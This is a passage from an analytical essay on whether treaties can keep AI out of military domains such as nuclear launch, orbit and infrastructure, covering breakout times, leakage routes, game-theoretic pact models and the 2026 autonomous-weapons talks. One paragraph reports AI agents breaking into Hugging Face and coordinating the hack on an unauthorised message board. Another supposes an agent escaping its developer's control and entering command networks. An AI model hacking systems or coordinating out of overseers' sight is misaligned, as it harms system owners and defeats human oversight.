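| AI in orbital weapons | Clear for a satellite's path, poor for who chose to fire | The shot, but not the software | Orders given in advance, simple automation | No treaty; the main space powers are arming | Much, for hitting missiles early |
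| AI in infrastructure | Depends on defining learned systems | Domestic regulators can, rivals can't | Forecasts, neighbouring grids | No treaty; each country makes its own rules | Quite a lot, for efficiency and security |

All four weapons treaties set a precise outer boundary, such as a latitude or a distance from the coast, with a vaguer rule inside it. An AI exclusion would consist almost entirely of vaguer rules, because it makes little difference where a model runs. The closest equivalent to a precise boundary in the AI cases is a minimum distance between satellites, which limits their movement whether a person or an AI is steering.

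Only the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors free access to the whole area it covers, and governments had the least to hide there. In orbit and on the seabed, they relied instead on large deployments being hard to conceal, an approach that doesn't work for detecting software in a command post.

### Do treaties only ban what nobody wants?

Sceptics explain the record by saying that states keep out of domains they have no wish to be in. Scharre and Lamberth come close to this view, finding that bans on putting weapons in new places succeeded only where the military value was low.

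The documents give considerable support to the idea that states tend to ban what they were already willing to forgo. At an American meeting on seabed weapons in May 1968, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called such deployments futile and very expensive. The minutes of the Committee of Principals also record a warning that even one small deep-water research submarine had cost $60 million, and that a working weapons system would cost enormously more. The US was also showing restraint in orbit before the treaty on space weapons. A 1963 US policy paper, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, ruled out putting weapons of mass destruction in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained too. Argentina and Brazil joined the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone after they had lost interest in unsupervised nuclear work, and Israel has never joined such a zone.

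If the sceptics are right, governments will readily promise that AI won't launch missiles by itself but will refuse to give up AI that helps them interpret a warning, which is roughly how they have behaved so far.

One reply is that interests change, and a treaty still binds governments after their interests have changed. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the 1968 meeting to think about the problems of the next 20 years, when the ocean floor might be a desirable place for American missiles. Decades later, it seems to have become desirable for Russia instead. Deutsche Welle's *NATO Suspects Russia May Be Placing Nuclear Missiles on the Ocean Floor* (2026) relays a German television investigation, according to which NATO intelligence has tracked activity by Russia's Northern Fleet that suggests attempts to place nuclear missiles there. The news agency RBC-Ukraine,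 reporting the same investigation, adds that the missile, Skif, is a modified version of one already in service on Russian submarines and was first tested several years ago.

A promise that required states to give up almost nothing in 1971 may now require them to give up something they want. This answers the objection that such treaties are pointless, but it doesn't show that states will comply with them. A treaty is first really tested when someone starts to want what it forbids. Two such tests are under way, over Skif and the suspected Russian nuclear satellite, and neither has a known result.

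Another reply is that closing a domain early makes it harder to enter later. A weapon in service has crews, contractors and officers who will defend it. Scharre and Lamberth note that a ban on a new technology may face fewer of these advocates. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs could cite only a possible future need for seabed weapons, and their own staff expected the government to overrule them, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. Once the treaty existed, an American president who wanted such weapons would have had to withdraw from it publicly or risk being caught violating it. That might deter a government with only a mild interest in the weapons, but probably not one that thought its survival was at stake.

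The treaties also banned some things that people wanted. The Outer Space Treaty bans military bases on the Moon, and the US Army had planned one in 1959. *The Province of All Mankind* describes the plan, Project Horizon, which ran to more than 400 pages and included a nuclear reactor and a crew of up to twelve. Construction could have begun in 1964. The Army asked for the kind of priority that the Manhattan Project had been given.

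The Army wanted the base, but the government never built it and had dropped the plan well before the treaty. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that the United States didn't want it. But the US position came out of an argument among officials. Buono's book finds that political and ethical objections did as much as cost and technology to defeat the more provocative space projects of the period. A treaty can put the result of such an argument into law, which makes the argument harder to reopen.

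The best counterexample is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which is not in the table. It is also a domain exclusion, since it left nuclear tests lawful underground. Both superpowers had been testing in space. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the United States had carried out five such tests and the Soviet Union four. The tests had military value, and they could show effects that an underground test could not. After the Argus series in 1958, President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that electrons from an explosion could get trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, where they might damage electronics in space and disrupt radio communications.

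The two governments gave up testing in space anyway. *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn, 2012) lists no provisions in their treaty for settling disputes, enforcing the rules or checking compliance. It helped that outsiders could detect a test in space, that one American test had damaged satellites, and that most testing could continue underground.

That last reason suggests a better version of the sceptical argument, which is that states will give up a place or a use if something they are keeping does most of the same job. Submarines did the job of seabed missiles, and land-based missiles did the job of bombs in orbit. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban on blinding lasers still lets armies use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

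The substitute that makes an exclusion acceptable can also make it useless, as submarines largely did with the Seabed Treaty. An exclusion achieves more when the substitute lacks the danger that prompted the exclusion. Underground nuclear tests, for example, did not fill low orbit with radiation. By that standard, keeping AI out of the launch itself looks sensible, because officers with keys can launch a missile without the risk that software will do it by mistake. Automatic firing at missiles soon after launch is much harder to give up, because the substitute is a person, and giving that person 30 seconds to decide could require 2,000 more interceptors.

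### What so few cases can show

Nobody can observe how states would have behaved during the Cold War without the treaties. There is no unregulated equivalent of Antarctica, and no comparison group of similar places that might show how often states would have stayed away voluntarily.

A rough calculation shows how little the successes prove. Suppose a remote place has an 80% chance of staying free of the banned weapons for fifty years without a treaty, and a 95% chance with one that works. Someone who begins undecided about whether such treaties work, and then sees three places stay free, should raise the probability that they work from 50% to

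0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.80³) ≈ 63%

The inputs are guesses, but any inputs will give a weak result if the places were likely to stay empty anyway.

Even 63% is a generous estimate, because it treats the three cases as independent. The same two superpowers shaped all of them, and each treaty made the next one easier to imagine. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that American officials first justified the Antarctic restrictions as a one-off, but some soon saw possibilities elsewhere, and later proposals were broadly inspired by the treaty. In 1968 Rusk asked why the reasoning that had closed Antarctica and outer space shouldn't apply to the seabed. If the three cases are counted as one, the estimate falls to 54%.

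A longer list doesn't help much. Lamberth and Scharre name seven successful bans that came before the weapon or base did, but four of them are the bans on nuclear weapons in space, nuclear weapons on the seabed, bases in Antarctica and bases on the Moon. A fifth, on biological weapons, did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme after it joined. That case may be the most relevant of the seven to AI, since laboratories, like computers, look much the same whatever they are used for.

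Scharre and Lamberth include older cases that do not resemble a bargain between hostile nuclear powers. Armies ignored two papal bans on the crossbow. Japan nearly abandoned firearms for about 250 years, but a single government achieved this by controlling the gunsmiths.

Internal government records are better evidence of the treaties' influence than the outcomes are. They show officials objecting to a nuclear interceptor because it would break the Outer Space Treaty, and generals opposing the Seabed Treaty because they expected it to bind their successors. Both episodes suggest that the treaties had some effect inside the US government. Comparable Soviet records would be very useful, because the argument over these treaties relies so heavily on American files. The cases also show that enemies can agree on an exclusion without trusting each other, but they can't establish that such an agreement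 would survive a strong military reason to break it.

### Breakout time

An exclusion protects its members if they can discover a breach and do something about it before the cheating state finishes. With *D* for the time to detect the breach, *R* for the time to respond and *B* for the breakout time, the condition is

*D* + *R* < *B*

The figures below are invented, but the differences in scale are realistic.

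| Breach | Time to detect | Time to respond | Breakout time | Are the others protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers on the seabed | 2 years | 2 years | 5 years | Yes, by a year |
| Military base on an empty continent | 1 month | 6 months | 10 months | Yes, by 3 months |
| AI model loaded onto computers already connected to a command network | 6 months, at the next inspection | 1 day | 6 hours | No |

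The first row is the least certain. At the 1968 meeting, President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, argued that secret deployment on the seabed would be difficult because the owner would have to move a great deal of material and build a communications system that others might detect. *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* records agreement that the United States could almost certainly detect large-scale construction but would struggle to tell what was being built. Officials had not agreed that they could detect a violation in time.

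Breakout times also shrink when a treaty permits the slow part of the work. Developing a seabed missile takes years, but a state that has already adapted a submarine missile for the seabed and tested it only needs to put it in place. Sputnik-S, the suspected Russian nuclear satellite, could reportedly be in space within 60 days. AI is the extreme example. Training and testing a model can take months or years, but a domain exclusion permits all of that work, and the breach begins only when somebody copies the model file to a system in the excluded domain.

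If a state broke an AI treaty by copying a file, other states could do the same just as quickly. A fast response helps if the worry is that a rival will gain an advantage, provided somebody notices the breach. It helps much less if the worry is that faulty software will start a war, because war is more likely when both sides run faulty software than when only one does.

Negotiators could shorten *D* or lengthen *B*. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that continuously monitor a military system and alert inspectors when its software changes. Detection might then take minutes, but they warn that a routine update just before a conflict could look like cheating and make the crisis worse. Even with instant detection, a six-hour installation would leave very little time to respond.

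Lengthening *B* looks more promising. Lamberth and Scharre also propose building approved code into the hardware, either in memory that nobody can rewrite or in single-purpose chips. To add AI, a state would then have to replace parts in every console, lay new cables and test the result. If that took three months, inspectors came monthly and the other side needed a month to respond, the condition would hold with a month to spare.

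A treaty that excludes AI may therefore have to ban things that aren't AI. For a launch system, it might ban general-purpose processors, remote software updates and data links to the networks where analysts use language models. Armed forces would dislike these rules because engineers could no longer fix a fault by sending out new software, and a state would have to show inspectors some of its most secret equipment.

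Work on broader AI agreements uses similar reasoning to decide how much notice a state should give before it leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for a treaty that caps training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The leading members would then have time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build. A notice period for leaving a domain exclusion could provide similar time, but only if the departing state announced its plans, and a state that could break out in six hours has little reason to do so.

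### Four routes of leakage

Physical weapons got around the older treaties aboard particular vehicles, such as submarines and visiting warships. AI could get around an exclusion by giving advice, by working through the systems that supply information, by being called something else, or by breaking in.

Advice is the most obvious way for AI to enter a domain despite a treaty. Automation bias can turn an officer's approval into a formality, and counting approvals won't reveal this. An officer may accept 999 of 1,000 recommendations because the software is excellent or because the officer has stopped thinking about them. A better check is to insert recommendations that are known to be wrong and see who objects. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Commanders could run such tests in drills, but they would be reluctant to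 let a rival see the scores.

AI is harder to deal with in the systems that supply information to one where it is banned, because the ban has no natural stopping point. Negotiators could extend it from the launch system to the warning centre and then to intelligence reports, but each extension would cover more people and equipment and need more intrusive inspection.

A more limited rule would keep AI out of one source of information. For example, AI could process the data from warning satellites while conventional programs with published rules handled the radar, so a leader could at least see when the two disagreed. The rule would offer less protection if the people reading the radar had already seen the AI's conclusion.

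Governments could evade a treaty by renaming their systems, because AI has no settled definition. Companies have often called ordinary software AI to sell it, and a treaty would give governments the opposite incentive. They could describe a trained model as signal processing or a planning aid. They might not even have to mislead anyone. An engineer could use a learned system to find the best thresholds for an alarm and then type them into a conventional program, which would contain no AI even though AI had determined how it behaves.

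Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding the problem of defining AI by regulating something that stays the same whatever it is called. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they contain AI. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, because limits on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. The drawback is that such rules also prohibit harmless or useful things. For nuclear launch, the equivalent is to specify which person must act, without defining AI in the treaty.

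The last route does not require anyone to cheat or to decide to let AI in. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluation group METR, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

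A military command network should be much harder to enter than a public website, but isolation doesn't fully protect it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. A government could honestly promise not to install AI in its launch system and still end up with AI there if a rival's agent, or one that had escaped its developer's control, got in.

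Members of an exclusion treaty would therefore have to keep others from putting AI in the protected systems, as well as not installing it themselves. They would have to isolate those systems, control who can bring in software and equipment, and search for intruders. Memory that nobody can rewrite would help too, since an intruder could not leave anything permanent in it. The treaty would also need a rule for AI found in a protected system. Its presence would not prove that the owner had broken a promise, so the treaty could require the owner to report the intrusion and remove the software within a fixed time, and treat concealment as the violation. But few governments would want to tell a rival that their nuclear command network had been open to attack.

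Security can also conflict with verification. Every monitor inspectors attach to a command system is another device that somebody might hack, and every visit gives a foreign team a chance to learn how the defences work.

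## States and suppliers that stay outside

A state that joins an exclusion treaty gives up a use of AI that rivals outside the treaty can keep. A model with three states helps distinguish cases where the state still gains from joining from cases where it would be foolish to join without those rivals.

### When a partial pact pays

Suppose each of three rivals gains 2 from using AI in some military domain and loses 3 for each rival that uses it there. The numbers are invented. If all three use it, each gets

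2 − 3 − 3 = −4

If all three abstain, each gets 0. If two abstain and the third refuses, the two abstainers get −3 each and the outsider does best, with 2. The partial pact still helps its members, because −3 is better than −4.

Now suppose that using AI becomes worth 4 once any rival uses it, because a state without it would be too slow to defend itself. If all three states use it, each gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. If only one uses it, the other two still get −3 each, so they would do better to use it too. A pact between two states therefore fails, although a pact of all three would still give each state 0.

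AI might also endanger the state that uses it. If using it is therefore worth, say, −1 to that state, the state should abstain whatever its rivals do.

| Value of a state's own use | All three use AI | Two abstain, one uses it (result for each abstainer) | All three abstain | One state secretly breaks a pact of three (result for the cheat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, rising to 4 if a rival uses it | −2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
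| Always −1 | −7 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

More generally, let *v* be the value of a state's own use when rivals use AI, *h* the harm from each rival that does, and *k* the number of members. A pact leaves its members better off than universal use if

(*k* − 1)*h* > *v*

Each member gives up *v* but avoids harm *h* from each of the other *k* − 1 members. If *v* = 4 and *h* = 3, members lose from a pact of two but gain from a pact of three, even if six other states stay outside. Real rivals aren't interchangeable, though, so a state that fears one neighbour above all needs that neighbour in the pact.

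Even a pact of all three needs a way to detect cheating. In the first two rows of the table, a state that cheats alone gets 2 instead of 0. If these are yearly figures, ten years of undetected cheating would gain it 20. If everyone starts using AI once the cheating is discovered, the state would lose that gain after five years in the first row and ten years in the second. The threat of the pact collapsing is therefore a weaker deterrent where AI becomes more valuable once rivals have it.

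Launch authority probably belongs in the last row, since software that can fire nuclear missiles by mistake endangers its owner. A government could keep AI out of that role without waiting for other states to do the same. It might decide otherwise if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union feared when it built Perimeter.

Fast interception and cyber defence look more like the second row. If one country's satellites fire automatically, a rival that waits 30 seconds for an officer's approval may lose its satellites first. Restraint therefore requires agreement from every rival that could exploit the delay. In cyber defence those rivals include criminal groups, which cannot sign a treaty, so a promise not to defend networks with AI may never be worth making.

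### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. According to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

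Much of the work has been about where the boundary lies. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a dispute over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most states feared it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Many others thought selecting a target already included identifying it. Most states accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a description of what people must contribute, but disagreed about whether the law already requires it.

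In early September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine states abstained (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The previous year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), had passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support already had little room to grow, and the states that mattered most were still opposed.

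The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates had to work informally.

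*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol, but the text grew weaker during the week. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

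Russia considers restrictions premature, while the United States prefers a non-binding instrument. Some governments also argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Military interest is probably another reason. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without a link is more useful when the enemy jams well. A side that held back alone would be at a disadvantage, as in the second row of the table.

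The consensus rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a reasonable purpose, because a protocol that the main military powers reject would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated. The convention's members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, so consensus can work when no important state badly wants the weapon. But the rule also lets opponents weaken a text they may never accept. The convention's latest protocol dates from 2003.

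Opposition has continued after the subject moved to a different UN meeting. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend a June exchange on military AI in Geneva, and that Russia opposed any binding measures. Several nuclear-armed states had also voted against Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, although it was not binding.

### A ban without the main military powers

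Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention. Two groups of governments did this when consensus talks failed them, producing the 1997 landmine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the next two years produce and on the majority's political will.

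The landmine ban shows what a treaty can achieve even when some states stay outside it. It forbids using, making, stockpiling and transferring mines designed to explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. In 2025, 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a charity that removes mines.

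Members of the treaty banning landmines could benefit from it without the great powers because mines mostly kill people in the country where they are laid, often long after the war. A country at peace therefore benefits from giving up mines regardless of what other countries do.

That changed for Russia's neighbours after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, Poland last, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their governments decided that mines could slow an invasion and that they should not give up a weapon their likely enemy kept. In the model's terms, mines became more valuable to them once a rival outside the pact was using them. Norway has stayed in, although it also borders Russia.

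Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Many of these casualties occur where states never joined the mine ban or where armed groups ignore it, so they don't show that the ban was useless. But outsiders can still cause a great deal of harm, as these casualties show, and can eventually lead members to withdraw.

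A treaty on autonomous weapons would have some of the same benefits. It could close some markets, make banks wary of investing, and let members refuse to support an ally's forbidden operations. But autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines, which can be photographed in the ground, because a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one flown by a pilot. The states with the most reason to fear Russian or Chinese weapons would probably be the first to leave, if they joined at all.

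### Regional zones

Latin America and the Caribbean might be an easier place to start. In February 2023, more than 30 of the region's governments adopted the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica, which called for states to urgently negotiate a binding treaty on autonomy in weapons. That September, the Caribbean Community, an association of 15 states and territories, issued a declaration with the same aim. Neither document created a zone or banned anything.

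Latin America and the Caribbean already have a nuclear-weapon-free zone and an agency to run it. Wars between states in the region are rare, so a member would give up little by renouncing autonomous weapons that its neighbours had also renounced. The governments could copy the waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which let willing states bring the treaty into force for themselves before the others joined. They could later ask outside powers to promise not to use such weapons in the zone.

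Gangs and rebel groups that already fly armed drones would remain outside a zone in Latin America, and governments fighting them might want exceptions for their police. The zone would also do nothing to restrain the armies now fighting with drones. But states could use it to test verification methods, such as the sealed records of drone attacks that Gubrud and Altmann propose, where the stakes are lower. That experience might be the zone's most useful result.

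### When a supplier refuses

Treaties bind states, but companies develop the most capable AI. A company can undermine a treaty by selling to states that have not joined it. It can also set stricter limits than its own government wants, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026.

Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models to the US armed forces, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that elected leaders and military commanders, not a contractor, should decide how the country defends itself.

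When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage American systems. The government made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

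Both sides have a point about who should decide. A company answers to its owners and customers, and a general cannot base plans on software that the supplier might restrict during a war. But limiting use to "any lawful purpose" offers little protection where no law prohibits a use, and no American law bans autonomous weapons. A legislature could settle the question better than the two sides could in a contract.

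The appeals ruling also creates a difficulty for treaties. A supplier that kept some control over its models could help enforce an exclusion, for example by making them refuse to operate a weapon. But the Pentagon treated that kind of control as a danger even when the supplier was American, and a government with that concern would probably not accept it from a foreign company.

A government can also easily get round a single supplier's refusal by buying from another. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies can change their minds too, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

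Anthropic's limits also left room for decision support. Klare notes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Governments have promised the same arrangement for nuclear weapons, and it has the same weakness in both cases.

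A treaty could give suppliers clearer duties. The landmine ban forbids member states from helping anyone carry out prohibited activities and requires them to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. A treaty excluding AI from a domain could do the same, and could also bar governments from penalising companies that refuse prohibited work. A company that refused would then be acting in line with the state's treaty commitments rather than against its policy.

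### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, weaken supplier controls further. A developer can set licence conditions but cannot see who runs the model or recall copies. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else.

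The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. Finke puts China's overall lag at about seven months. This lag would matter in a contest to build the most capable AI, but much less in an excluded domain, where an older model may be good enough to recognise a tank or rank a list of targets.

Open weights affect some domains more than others. Downloading a model does not give a country nuclear missiles, so open weights do not increase the number of countries that must agree on launch authority. But they could enable many more states and private groups to attack a power grid. A rule on such attacks would need the cooperation of far more states and would still not cover private groups that operate without a state.

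### Who has to join before a treaty takes effect

Entry rules determine how much a state risks by joining early.

| Treaty | When it takes effect | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | At once for states that waive its conditions | Three months' notice, giving reasons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | After the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others ratified | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
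| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | After 44 named states ratify, which has not happened | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Landmine ban | After any 40 states ratified | Six months' notice, but not during a war |

A treaty that needs few ratifications can take effect quickly but may leave out every important state, as happened with the Moon Agreement, which needed only five. Requiring ratification by named essential states avoids this but gives each of them a veto. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states it requires, including the United States, Russia and China.

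In the model, the choice also affects whether a reluctant state joins. If the other two will abstain without it, it gets 2 by staying out and 0 by joining, so it stays out. If they will abstain only once it joins, then when it stays out every state uses AI and it gets −4 or −2, so joining is better. The others' threat to use AI unless it joins is believable when AI becomes more valuable once a rival has it, because they would do worse by abstaining without it. The threat is less believable when the value stays at 2, because they would gain by abstaining even without it.

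Willing states might as well begin a pact on launch authority at once. A pact on fast interception should probably take effect only once the United States, Russia and China have all joined, though this could delay it as long as the proposed Middle East nuclear-weapon-free zone has been delayed.

As a compromise, members of an AI exclusion could promise to abstain only while their rivals did. The 1925 ban on using poison gas is a precedent. Many states joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind, and some would not be bound towards states that had not joined. A conditional promise would reduce members' risk if an outsider used the forbidden software. But to retaliate promptly, members would have to keep that software ready, which would leave the treaty with almost no breakout time.

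### Leaving, and reasons to stay

If leaving is easy, more states will join, but the agreement offers less assurance to those that stay. The usual compromise is a clause like the Seabed Treaty's, which allows withdrawal in response to extraordinary events, but Finke notes that members can still disagree over whether a withdrawal is valid. For example, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

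Leaving out an exit clause would not make a treaty permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can still leave if the others agree, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside the agreement overtook its members in AI. That argument would be weaker for members of a domain exclusion, because their promise would not have stopped them from developing AI.

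The landmine ban does not let members leave while they are at war. This rule is meant to hold them to the ban when they most want to break it, but it has had mixed results. Ukraine cannot leave while it is fighting, so it says it has "suspended" the treaty, though Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow this. The rule also gives a state that expects a war reason to leave before it begins, as other neighbours of Russia have now done. An AI exclusion with the same rule might lose members in the tense months before a war, when it was most needed.

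A fixed term could make governments less nervous about signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, after which its members made it permanent. For AI the term would have to be much shorter, perhaps five years, with a conference to decide on renewal. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will prepare for that. In an excluded domain, they could have software tested and ready to deploy.

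Members can also offer benefits to states that join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member has joined the protocol. An AI agreement could offer members secure chips, warnings about newly discovered software flaws, or help after an attack on a power grid. In the model, a state that would otherwise profit from staying outside would join if the benefit were worth more than 2.

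Such benefits would attract countries that depend on others for AI. They are unlikely to attract the United States or China, which already have most of what other members could offer. For these two to join, each would need to want the other to be bound by the treaty's limits.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A promise to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons would fit under human oversight. The G20 includes all five nuclear-weapon states and India, but not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

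The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not treaties, so the compact could end up as vague as the Geneva text. On nuclear launch, though, the G20's nuclear-armed members would be jointly repeating what each has already said, and none would have to wait for an outsider before keeping the promise.
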